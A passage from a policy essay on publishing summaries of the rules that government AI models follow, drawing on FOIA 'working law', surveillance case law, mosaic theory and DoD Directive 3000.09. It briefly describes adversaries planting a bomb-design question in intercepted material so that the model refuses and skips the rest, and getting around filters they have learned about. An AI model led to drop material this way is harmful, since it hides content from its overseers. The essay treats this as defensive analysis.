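US courts have drawn a similar line under the Freedom of Information Act. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), Sears requested memos from the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions. The memos explained the general counsel's decisions on whether to bring cases. The Supreme Court ordered the release of memos explaining why the general counsel had declined to bring a case, because those decisions were final and the memos showed the law the agency actually applied. It let the agency withhold memos that approved a case, since the board would decide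 those disputes later. Lawyers call an agency's final rules and reasons its "working law". Goitein quotes the Court's view that the act shows "a strong congressional aversion to secret (agency) law".

*Crooker v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms* (1981) is a closer parallel to AI rules. A federal appeals court let the bureau withhold parts of a manual that taught agents surveillance techniques. The court found that the manual was not secret law because it instructed agents and did not regulate the public. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected the appeals court's reading of the exemption, but the distinction between teaching a technique and regulating people is still useful.

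Under these cases, a staff memo proposing a relaxed behavior would be deliberation, and the final configuration an agency uses would be closer to working law. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington held that a Justice Department opinion was not the FBI's working law, because the office that wrote it could not set FBI policy and the FBI had not adopted it. If a company writes the spec, an agency could likewise argue that it is only the supplier's document. A public summary naming the official who approved each relaxation would make this harder to argue, because it would show that the agency had adopted the rule.

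Three invented instructions show where the line might fall:

- *"Treat reports from station 4 as more reliable than those from station 7."* This is operational detail. It changes how analysts weigh evidence that they already have, and publishing it would tell an adversary which station to avoid.
- *"If a resident appears in a foreign target's messages, infer the resident's religion and associates without asking a supervisor."* This is a rule. It applies to an open class of people, it changes what the agency does to them, and it removes a safeguard. The agency could publish all of it without naming a target or a source.
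- *"Flag visa applicants who have visited a listed region more than three times in two years."* This combines a rule with operational detail. Applicants should know that the model considers their travel history. The agency has a better reason to hide the list of regions and the number of trips, since people could plan around them.

One simple test is whether reversing an instruction would change what officials could do to a class of people. If it would, the instruction is a rule and the public should know its substance. If it would change only how officials do the same thing, the instruction can stay secret. The Pentagon already follows a similar division for autonomous weapons by publishing DoD Directive 3000.09 but not individual target lists.

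The test will not settle every case, because a change in technique, such as a lower threshold for calling two people associates, can bring thousands more people under suspicion. An auditor with the full text would have to judge such changes by their effects. The working law doctrine is a good reason to publish a rule, but it would not force an agency to release these changes, or even a clear rule like the one about residents. The doctrine mainly limits Exemption 5, which covers deliberation, and courts can still let the government withhold properly classified records under Exemption 1.

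Freedom of Information Act requests can also take so long that a developer may replace a model before the agency responds. The backlog reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and a simple request to the Department of Education took 171 days on average, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*.

### How much has to be published

European human rights law gives a more detailed answer about how much of the law must be public. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law". The European Court of Human Rights takes this to mean that people must have access to the law and be able to foresee, in general terms, how it might affect them. For secret surveillance, they don't need to be able to predict when the state will intercept their communications, since they could then avoid it.

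In *Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006), a journalist and a man who took messages for her challenged a German law that let the intelligence service screen international calls using search terms. The court rejected their complaint because the law had enough safeguards. It listed six things that a statute on interception must set out:

1. the kinds of offense that can justify interception
2. the categories of people whose communications the state may intercept
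3. a limit on how long interception lasts
4. the procedure for examining, using and storing the data
5. the precautions for sharing the data with others
6. the circumstances in which the state may or must erase the data

The public summary covers only whose data a model analyzes and for what purpose. It would not normally state how long an agency keeps the model's inferences, who else receives them or when the agency deletes them. For any category that involves personal data, the summary should add those three facts or name a public law that sets them out.

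In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the same court adapted the list for bulk interception and added supervision by an independent authority and independent review afterward. So published text alone is not enough under the Convention either.

*Liberty v GCHQ* tested more directly whether a summary can stand in for a secret text. After Snowden's leaks, the British civil liberties group Liberty and other organizations complained that GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, was receiving messages that the NSA had intercepted. GCHQ's internal rules for this were secret. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British intelligence agencies, examined the rules in closed hearings, and the government then agreed to disclose a short summary. According to the summary, the agencies would ask for raw intercepted messages only if a British warrant already covered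 them or, in exceptional circumstances, if the request did not get around British law. They would handle these messages under the same internal safeguards as those they intercepted themselves.

In December 2014 the tribunal held that the arrangements were now lawful. In February 2015 it held that they had breached the Convention before the disclosure, because the public had not known enough about the safeguards. As far as the decisions show, the rules themselves had not changed, so disclosing a few paragraphs of summary was enough to make the arrangements lawful. This strongly supports the idea that a state can meet a legal duty of publicity without publishing a secret text.

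However, the tribunal had examined the secret rules, so it could judge whether the summary was accurate and the safeguards were adequate. A summary from an agency that no outsider has audited deserves much less trust. The disclosure also happened only because of a leak and a lawsuit. In June 2015 the tribunal found that GCHQ had broken its own internal procedures when it handled the communications of two human rights organizations, in one case by keeping emails for too long. Neither organization could have discovered this from the summary. The government later moved the disclosed rules into a published code of practice, which is a better place for them than a court judgment.

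The American reform proposals would require less detail about each rule but cover more rules. Goitein wants every body that produces secret law to publish an index of it by date and general subject. She would allow secrecy only if disclosure were highly likely to cause death, serious injury or significant economic or property damage, and only for four years at a time, renewable at most twice. Rudesill also favors automatic expiry after about four years, and the Scholars Strategy Network (2016) summarizes another of his ideas, a public notice whenever the Justice Department issues a secret opinion. An index entry for an AI spec would put an agency only slightly above Level 1. Four years would also be too long for citizens to wait, because by then the agency would probably have stopped using the model. Expiry would be useful mainly for checking old summaries against the texts they summarized.

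### The secret framework for reviewing new models

A current dispute in the United States concerns rules that the government applies to AI developers. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order calls for a classified process to measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model before they release it to other trusted partners. It does not require this framework to be classified, and it rules out mandatory licensing.

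Developers can decline to join the framework, but they can't opt out of the NSA's assessment, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out. The government may share its assessments with them only "as appropriate". It could also use export controls to apply pressure. On 12 June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive, and Anthropic suspended worldwide access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Access to Mythos 5 first returned only for "trusted partners", and the government did not publish their names or the criteria for choosing them.

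The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete but declined to publish it. An official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text and then sued. Its *Complaint* (2026) seeks the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' identities and the criteria for access, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It argues that courts "cannot review action they cannot identify".

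The lawsuit produced very little. The White House science office released 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of interest blacked out. On 30 October the government refused to release any of 30 further records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms that the government withheld key documents despite an agreement in September. The list of records, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), includes a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. The government withheld it under Exemption 1 for classified records, Exemption 3 for records that other statutes protect, and Exemption 5.

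Under the *Sears* decision, the claim that the framework is deliberative looks weak, because the White House had called it complete and had reportedly shared it with companies. The claim that it is classified is harder to overcome, although it is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The government may have classified the document later, or only parts of it. Either way, an agency that wanted to keep an entire AI spec from the public could rely on the same exemption.

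The order is public and has roughly the three parts of a public summary: a type of capability, a fixed limit (no mandatory licensing) and the official who decides. But a developer can't tell whether the government will apply the order to its model, and a company left off the list of trusted partners can't find out why. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes publishing what triggers a review, how long it can last, who gets access, how a developer can appeal and what the public will learn. It cites export controls, under which the government published the encryption key lengths that triggered its rules but kept its assessment methods classified.

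Similar additions would improve a public summary of a government configuration. For each relaxed category, the agency could name the law it relies on and the event that allows an analyst to use the category. De Mooy also wants annual figures on the number, length and outcomes of reviews. An agency could publish how many times a year it used each category on residents' data, in broad bands if exact numbers would reveal too much.

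## Whether publishing categories helps adversaries

Officials may accept that citizens should know the rules and still refuse to publish them, because adversaries would read them too. Their main argument is the mosaic theory, the claim that harmless pieces of information can reveal a secret when an adversary combines them. They can make this argument against a one-page summary as well as a full spec.

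A list of relaxed categories shows which missions use AI. A foreign intelligence service reading the invented summary for Larkfield Analyst would learn that the Foreign Assessments Office uses a model to identify the contacts of people abroad. The service could then tell its agents to exchange messages with dozens of strangers, which might mislead software more easily than an analyst who had followed those agents for years.

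The foreign service would also learn what the model still refuses to do. If no Larkfield model may profile residents based on religion or lawful protest, an agent could organize through a congregation or a protest group. If the model gives no help with nuclear weapons, the service could paste a question about bomb design into a document it expects the Office to intercept, hoping the model will refuse to process the rest.

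Comparing successive versions might reveal the most. Smugglers who compared versions 2 and 3 would see that the Office relaxed its model's limits on weapons smuggling between June and September. If they had changed their routes in May, they could guess that the Office had noticed. They could then check that guess against budgets, job advertisements, contracts and their own losses, such as a seized shipment. Each entry might be harmless on its own, but the agency could not be sure what an outsider would infer from the entries together.

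### How courts came to accept the argument

American courts have accepted this kind of reasoning for more than fifty years. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, made the comparison with a mosaic in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). Twenty-seven people and organizations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued over the NSA's alleged interception of their international messages. They wanted the government to confirm or deny that the NSA had acquired those messages.

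The court refused to order even that. It reasoned that the plaintiffs and the foreign organizations they wrote to would know which circuits had carried their messages. If the government said yes for some plaintiffs and no for others, a foreign government that had written to several of them could compare the answers to work out which circuits the NSA monitored. The judges examined classified affidavits before ruling, but held that courts owe the "utmost deference" to such claims of secrecy.

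The same opinion described the purposes of the NSA's watchlists, such as investigating terrorism, drug trafficking and possible foreign influence over domestic groups, and reported that the lists had included about 1,200 Americans. The court protected the identities, dates and methods but published what amounted to a list of categories. Judge David Bazelon, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, objected that the ruling let the government shield unlawful surveillance from the people it had targeted.

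The U.S. Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *CIA v. Sims* is harder for supporters of a public summary to answer. It concerned MKULTRA, the CIA's secret research on brainwashing and interrogation. The Court let the agency withhold researchers' names, and also the names of their institutions, because a knowledgeable observer could often use the institution to identify the researcher. It added that disclosing the subject of the agency's inquiries may do as much harm as disclosing its sources. For example, if the CIA subscribed to an obscure Eastern European technical journal, revealing that could make the journal useless to it.

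A journal is much more specific than a category such as identifying covert influence campaigns. Still, the Court's remark about subject matter covers categories in principle, and an agency's lawyers would cite it. The Court also thought that merely explaining why information must stay secret could help a foreign intelligence service. That counts against the AI Futures Project's idea of giving a reason for every deletion.

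Courts deferred most to the government after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The government detained more than 700 people on immigration charges during its investigation, and others on criminal charges or as witnesses. Civil liberties groups asked for the detainees' names, their lawyers' names, and the dates and places of detention. In *Center for National Security Studies v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2003), two of three D.C. Circuit judges let the department withhold all the details in dispute. They accepted that a complete list would give terrorist groups a "composite picture" of the investigation, including which of their members investigators had missed.

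The groups suing answered that terrorists already knew which of their members had disappeared. The majority replied that official confirmation still has value, since an organization might not know about a member the government had briefly held, released and kept under surveillance. Attorney General John Ashcroft welcomed the ruling for denying terrorists a "virtual roadmap" to the investigation (*Statement of Attorney General John Ashcroft*, 2003). Here too the department had published the broad types of detention and some totals, but kept the number of witnesses secret.

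Judge David Tatel, dissenting, accepted that some of the details might deserve secrecy but thought the majority had excused the department from separating them from the rest. Under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency that withholds a whole category of records has to show how releasing that category would cause harm.

David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, traced this history in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). He found the theory "essentially valid" but argued that agencies had applied it too broadly and in ways nobody could disprove, and that judges should examine it more closely. Jaffer's *The Mosaic Theory* (2010) similarly calls the theory uncontroversial as a fact about the world but notes that the government usually presents it as an argument. That distinction matters for AI because the fact that pieces of information can combine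 does not show that a particular entry in a summary would reveal anything when combined with other information.

Pozen said in a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, that by late 2005 requesters had defeated the theory only once under the Freedom of Information Act. That case was *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, in which a reporter requested summary statistics on search warrants that let the FBI delay telling the target. The government argued that adversaries could use the statistics to change their tactics. The court made its own assessment of the claim, found it too weak and ordered the release. In April 2005, the Department of Justice (2005) published a national total for these warrants, 155 since late 2001. A public summary might contain similar totals.

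There is little public evidence of how often adversaries assemble a damaging mosaic. According to Senior Judge Williams, the FBI once tested the theory in an exercise called Operation Mosaic, which its director described in a 1982 article. When a requester later sought the FBI's records on its use of the theory, the bureau withheld some of them. In *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019), the D.C. Circuit overturned a ruling in the FBI's favor because the bureau had not explained its decisions well enough. Judges sometimes ask for reasons, but an agency that explains itself in detail will usually win.

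### Which details would let a target evade the system

Tatel's demand that the government separate harmful details from harmless ones suggests a way to test the objection. The examples below are invented.

| Kind of information | Example | What a target could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Category name | The model infers whom people abroad know from their messages | Take more care in general, or stop sending messages |
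| Threshold | The model flags an applicant after more than three visits to a region in two years | Stop at three visits |
| Trigger phrase | The model flags any message that mentions "the blue container" | Use another phrase |
| Date of change | The agency added the category on 14 August | Look for what happened just before that date |
| Unit name | The port office's third analysis group uses the model | Learn whom to bribe, hack or watch |

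A published detail helps a target evade the system when the target can easily act on it. A smuggler can stop using a phrase without difficulty and can usually plan around a limit of three visits. Avoiding a whole category, such as messages, is harder, because the smuggler would have to give them up or find a slower way to communicate. A careless criminal could still learn from a category name to be more careful, but most foreign intelligence services assume that their rivals try to read their messages.

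Dates and unit names rarely help an adversary evade the rules directly, but a date helps it guess what the agency has discovered, and a unit name gives it someone to attack. Citizens have little use for exact dates or unit names. The woman in the earlier example needs to know that the rule changed and which office approved the change, but not the day or the names of the analysts. A public summary can leave out thresholds, phrases, exact days and operating units without losing much.

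The public has to see the prohibitions, and although an adversary might exploit them, the gain would usually be small. If the model may not recommend detaining an adversary's agent, officials can still decide to detain that person, so the agent is no safer. Hiding a bomb question in a document so that the model refuses to process it is a more practical trick, but an agency can counter it by sending every refused document to an analyst. The agency can also publish the prohibition while keeping the wording of its filters secret. Chan's warning that a list of monitoring metrics could help attackers applies to the filters, not to the prohibition.

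### How much an adversary would learn

Information theory offers a rough way to compare disclosures. If an adversary thought a fact had probability *p*, learning that it is true gives log2(1/*p*) bits of information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers seemed equally likely. A disclosure gives more information the more surprising it is, and almost none if the adversary already expected it.

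If a foreign service already thinks it 95 percent likely that the Office uses a model to translate intercepted messages, publishing the category gives it log2(1/0.95), or about 0.07 bits of information. If the model flags people whose score passes a certain setting, and the service considers 1,000 settings equally likely, publishing the setting gives it log2(1,000), or about 10 bits, roughly 135 times as much.

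By the same calculation, changes to the list are more sensitive than the list itself. If the service thought there was only a 5 percent chance that a smuggling category would appear this quarter, its appearance gives about 4.3 bits of information. The date of a change also gives information. If a change could have happened on any day in the past two years, disclosing the exact day gives about 9.5 bits, while disclosing only the quarter gives 3.

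Readers can also learn from the categories a list omits. Larkfield's invented summary lists every relaxed category, so readers can tell that the model has no relaxed behavior for attacking computer networks, for example. If the service had thought this 50% likely, it gains one bit of information. It does not learn that the Office never attacks networks, since the Office could use people or other software.

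These numbers depend on the adversary. A small smuggling ring might have thought it only 20 percent likely that anyone was mapping its contacts, and would gain 2.3 bits from an entry that gave a foreign service almost no new information. An agency can't know these probabilities exactly, but it could estimate them by asking a few analysts who have seen only public material what they think the model does, before showing them the draft summary.

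The number of bits a disclosure reveals also doesn't measure its harm. Revealing an internal unit number chosen from 1,000 possibilities gives about 10 bits and might be useless. Revealing whether an agency is intercepting a particular person's messages gives one bit if yes and no seemed equally likely, but it could end an investigation. In *Halkin*, the answers for all 27 plaintiffs would have given at most 27 bits if each had seemed equally likely to be yes or no, yet the court thought they could expose the circuits the NSA monitored.

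Documents can also reveal more together than separately. Suppose an operation could be in any of eight regions. One document places it in the same region as last year's training exercise, without naming the region. Another gives the location of the exercise but doesn't mention the operation. Neither document alone reveals anything about where the operation is, but together they identify its region, which is 3 bits of information. This is the valid form of the mosaic theory, and adding up the bits for each document separately would miss it. An agency therefore has to check each new summary against everything it has already published.

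### Replies from doctrine, cryptography and the drone memo

Armies already publish general rules while keeping specific orders secret. The US Army and Marine Corps released their counterinsurgency manual in December 2006, during the war in Iraq, although insurgents could read it too. The manual explained how the forces meant to fight but not where they would be the next day. Publishing a relaxed category would likewise reveal a general rule but not a specific operation. Defenders of secrecy can reply that military doctrine changes every few years, whereas an agency might change its model's rules every few months, so changes in a published summary would follow current operations more closely.

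CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) provides some evidence that even experts from rival states see room for openness. After nearly two years of discussion, American, Chinese, European and Indian experts agreed that states should publicly release aspects of how they test military AI. The talks were unofficial, and the experts called for disclosing testing processes, not permitted tasks, so their agreement only indirectly supports a public summary.

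*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) separates secrets by how much outsiders know about them. A secret is shallow if people know that the government is hiding something of a certain kind, and deep if they have no idea that it exists. According to Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010), Pozen accepts that deep secrets may sometimes be necessary but proposes that the government disclose secret activities in general terms and that other agencies and branches oversee them. A public summary would turn a deep secret about an AI model into a shallow one. That would help citizens a great deal, since they can't request records they have never heard of, but would give much less to an adversary that already suspected the activity.

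In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key. Designers should assume that the rest of the system will leak and rely only on the key staying secret, because a key is much easier to replace. By this reasoning, if an agency's model fails as soon as an enemy learns its categories, the system is weak and secrecy only delays the failure.

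Kerckhoffs's principle fits some parts of an AI system better than others. Thresholds, trigger phrases and watchlists resemble a key, since an agency can keep them secret and change them quickly. A model's refusals are less like a cipher, because nobody can prove that they will hold, and someone who knows exactly how the filters work may find a way around them. The principle is therefore a good reason to publish categories, but not filters.

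A lawsuit over drone strikes tested whether a government can discuss its rules in public and still keep its operations secret. In 2011 a US drone strike in Yemen killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen whom officials linked to al-Qaeda. *The New York Times* and the American Civil Liberties Union requested the Justice Department's legal opinions on such killings. According to the Second Circuit's opinion in *The New York Times Company v. United States* (2014), the government at first refused even to confirm that some of the documents existed, while senior officials gave speeches defending the killings.

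The court in New York ordered the government to release a redacted version of the main memo. EPIC's *New York Times v. DOJ* quotes the court's reasoning that the government had given up secrecy for the legal reasoning because officials had assured the public that the killings were lawful and the government had published a detailed legal analysis. But the court also found that the government had properly classified the memo and had not given up secrecy for any operational detail, according to the Department of Justice's *New York Times Co. v. DOJ*. Limb's *New York Times Co. v. United States Department of Justice* (2019) reports that in October 2015 the same court ruled that the department did not have to disclose other documents.

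Lawyers call this official acknowledgment. The case suggests that judges can separate the rules in a public summary from the operations carried out under them. Agency lawyers may instead conclude that saying nothing in public is safer in court. But the risk of publishing seems modest. In *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990), the D.C. Circuit required the earlier disclosure to be as specific as the information requested and to match it. By that standard, publishing a category such as "analyzes intercepted messages of people outside the country" would not force an agency to reveal whose messages it had analyzed. Under *Sims*, one director's decision to disclose does not bind the next. An agency would be more likely to have to disclose significant interpretations of its published prohibitions, but those belong in the summary anyway.

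### Making a summary less revealing

An agency can reduce what adversaries learn without going back to publishing nothing. The simplest method is to make the categories coarser. An entry can leave out the region, the language and the technique, but it should be exact about whose rights are at stake. In particular, it should say whether the model analyzes residents' data, because citizens need that fact most and a foreign target gains little from knowing it.

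Publishing on fixed dates, such as the three-month schedule already described, hides the exact day of a change. In the calculation above, revealing only the quarter instead of the exact day removes 6.5 of the 9.5 bits.

Delaying publication goes further, because an agency that publishes each change six months late can often finish an operation before its opponents read about the rule behind it. But the delay harms everyone else. A person could lose a visa under a rule that nobody outside the agency had seen, and the agency might replace the model before the entry appeared. Delay makes sense for changes that the agency can connect to a particular operation, if auditors learn of them immediately. It does little to protect a permanent capability, which will be just as sensitive in six months.

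Agencies could also publish a joint summary. If 16 agencies did this, and an adversary thought each equally likely to be behind a new category, the summary would withhold the 4 bits of information needed to identify the agency. A smuggler would learn that some agency had relaxed a rule, but not whether it was the navy or the tax office. Citizens would also find it harder to know where to send a complaint or records request. A joint summary is therefore best for foreign intelligence agencies that rarely deal with the public. An immigration office should publish its own summary, since applicants already know that it is deciding their cases.

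Some entries would still reveal too much. The category itself may be the secret, as when no outsider suspects that a model can read a certain kind of encrypted traffic. In other cases, only one target could fit the category, or publishing a change to the rules would expose an operation that will outlast any reasonable delay in publication. An entry vague enough to be safe in these cases would contain nothing useful, so the agency should be able to withhold it.

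If an agency withholds an entry, it can no longer claim that its summary lists every relaxed category. It could publish the number of withheld categories, give auditors the full entries and set a date for reviewing each one. An adversary would learn something from the number, but in most cases far less than from the entry. Insiders could also check the number against what they know, so an employee who knew of three withheld categories would notice if the agency reported only one.

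## The US directive on autonomous weapons as a precedent

The Pentagon has published its rules for autonomous weapons since 2012 but keeps nearly everything about individual weapons secret. The rules are in DoD Directive 3000.09, which binds the armed services and defense agencies. The Pentagon first issued it before UN talks on such weapons had begun. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the directive inadequate but credits the United States with being the first country to publish such a detailed policy. The directive's record shows how a public rule works when the cases under it stay classified.

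### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has chosen. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A missile that a soldier fires at one column of tanks is therefore semi-autonomous. A drone that searches an area for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, even if an operator is watching and can stop it.

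Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress, explains that the phrase concerns broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not a person's approval of every shot. It quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, with no single level of judgment that suits every situation. Another requirement is much easier to test. A weapon that cannot finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended must stop or request further input from an operator.

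Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, must approve a weapon before formal development. They check that the design allows enough human judgment and accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and that testing plans and a preliminary legal review exist. Before the military fields the weapon, a second approval is required, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials then check the test results, the training of operators, the final legal review, and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does something unintended. A later version with substantially different algorithms, missions, targets or operating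 environments needs both approvals again. A rule for AI models could likewise state which changes to a government configuration require a new approval.

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they select only equipment as targets
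- supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, also against equipment only
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

A supervised defensive weapon that selects people as targets would still need approval. In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review at the request of any of the four officials who carry it out. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The deputy secretary also approved the 2023 text, so the office that issues the directive can also waive the review it requires.

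The directive excludes cyber weapons, mines, unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for emerging capabilities, said that other policies cover cyber systems. For language models, the exclusion of systems that are not weapons probably matters most. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes how models already help troops identify likely targets, but a model that only lists targets for staff may not count as part of a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this gap by treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system.

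Compared with a public summary, the directive describes categories and names the people who decide, but it has no prohibitions that apply in every case and bans no particular weapon. Horowitz called the 2023 revision "not a major policy change" in Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023).

### How people have used the public text

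So far, the clearest benefit of publishing the directive is that outsiders can correct officials. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. Anyone can check this against the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. If the directive were secret, the public would have only the official's description. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) also explains that requiring human judgment does not mean requiring a human in the loop.

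Readers can also compare versions. The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduced, referred to intervention by "a human operator". The 2023 definition dropped the word "human", but the change is harmless because the glossary defines an operator as "a person". A summary written by the department might have left out the change, or mentioned it without the glossary entry, which could have made it look alarming.

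Legislators have relied on the directive's text too. After President Trump ordered a rapid rewrite, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) sent the defense secretary six questions. He could name the safeguards that might be weakened, such as limits on the area where a weapon operates and the ability to stop it. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including attacks based on an AI system's targeting recommendations, and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory.

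Congress has also passed laws that name the directive and impose duties connected to it. A law for fiscal year 2024 requires the defense secretary to tell the defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. Another requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. The newest, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, requires notice of each waiver within 30 days, with the reason for it, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex, but the section does not require anyone to publish it.

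Clear rules also benefit companies. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revised directive, with its flowchart and new working group to advise on reviews, turned a vague process into one that weapons programs could complete. Critics see this clarity as a fault, and the Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* warns that the directive could make these weapons easier to develop. Suppliers can also cite the directive, and OpenAI's 2026 contract with the Pentagon names the 2023 version.

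The public text did less to settle the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The company refused to let the department use its models for fully autonomous weapons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models are not reliable enough to power them. The directive gave both sides a definition to work from, although *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that people still cannot agree on what the term means. Outsiders could not use the directive to judge Amodei's claim, because the Pentagon has not published how reliable an autonomous weapon must be.

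### How easily the department can change it

A directive is much easier to change than a law. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 text may already have been replaced. The memorandum's stated policies include removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and requiring AI systems to be reliable and controllable. It does not require the Pentagon to publish the update. The department has chosen to release every version so far, but the law on changes to the directive requires it to inform only the committees.

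The duty to report waivers covers any successor directive, so the Pentagon cannot escape it by renaming the document. But if a new version exempted more weapons from the senior review, fewer programs would need a waiver, and Congress would receive fewer notices. Legislators would have to read the notices together with the directive to see why the number had fallen.

Congress could prevent this by writing the review into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would do so. The draft would also require the military to keep records of how weapons select targets and to track failures and near misses in a central repository. The House committee's shorter version would require the Pentagon to update the directive but leave it more discretion. Liang describes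 the Senate provisions' passage as uncertain.

Horowitz is less worried about a rewrite. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it deploys, although he would welcome a law that protects the human role in decisions to use force. His argument is fairly persuasive for weapons, since an unreliable one can kill the soldiers who use it. It is much weaker for the AI models that agencies use on civilians. An immigration office suffers little if its model wrongly links an applicant to a smuggler, so it has less reason of its own to keep a strict rule.

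The rules can also weaken while the published text stays the same. The directive makes the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for setting realistic testing standards and judging whether the weapons it oversees have met them. Liang reports that the department's 2026 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### Whether any weapon has gone through the review

Nobody outside the government can say which weapons senior officials have reviewed, what they decided, or how often the deputy secretary has waived the review. According to Human Rights Watch, the Congressional Research Service found in 2019 that no weapon was known to have gone through the review. A Pentagon spokesperson said the same year that no weapon had been required to undergo it. Breaking Defense later wrote that this could mean either that no weapon had met the criteria or that officials had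 waived the requirement.

Since then the Pentagon has disclosed less. At a briefing for civil society groups in January 2023, an official asked about reviews under the 2012 directive declined to comment "on individual weapons systems". When reporters asked again that autumn, the department stayed quiet, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

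The Congressional Research Service has become steadily more cautious about saying whether the United States has lethal autonomous weapons. In May 2023, it wrote that the country did not currently have them (*Defense Primer*, 2023). In January 2025, it wrote only that the country was not known to have them (*Defense Primer*, 2025). By March 2026, it wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing such weapons or had already done so. The changes may only reflect more careful drafting. Still, a member of Congress who read each edition would have grown less certain whether the country had these weapons, even though the published rules stayed the same over those three years.

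The exemptions could explain the lack of known reviews. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who approved the 2023 text, pointed to Aegis destroyers and the Phalanx gun, which shoots down incoming missiles, as evidence that the military had used autonomy for decades. Supervised defenses like these appear to fit the exemption for protecting bases and crewed vehicles. The Pentagon could therefore have had autonomous weapons for years without needing a senior review or breaking its own rule.

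Other explanations for the lack of known reviews are less reassuring, and a few yearly totals would distinguish between most of them. The Pentagon should already have these numbers, because a single office grants the waivers and the directive requires the acquisition rules to make programs document any claim that a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. The table shows what the totals would look like under four explanations.

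| What may have happened | Reviews | Waivers | Recorded exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every autonomous weapon was exempt | 0 | 0 | 1 or more |
| The deputy secretary waived the reviews | 0 | 1 or more | Any number |
| Officials reviewed weapons in secret | 1 or more | Any number | Any number |
| A service wrongly recorded a weapon as exempt | 0 | 0 | 1 or more |

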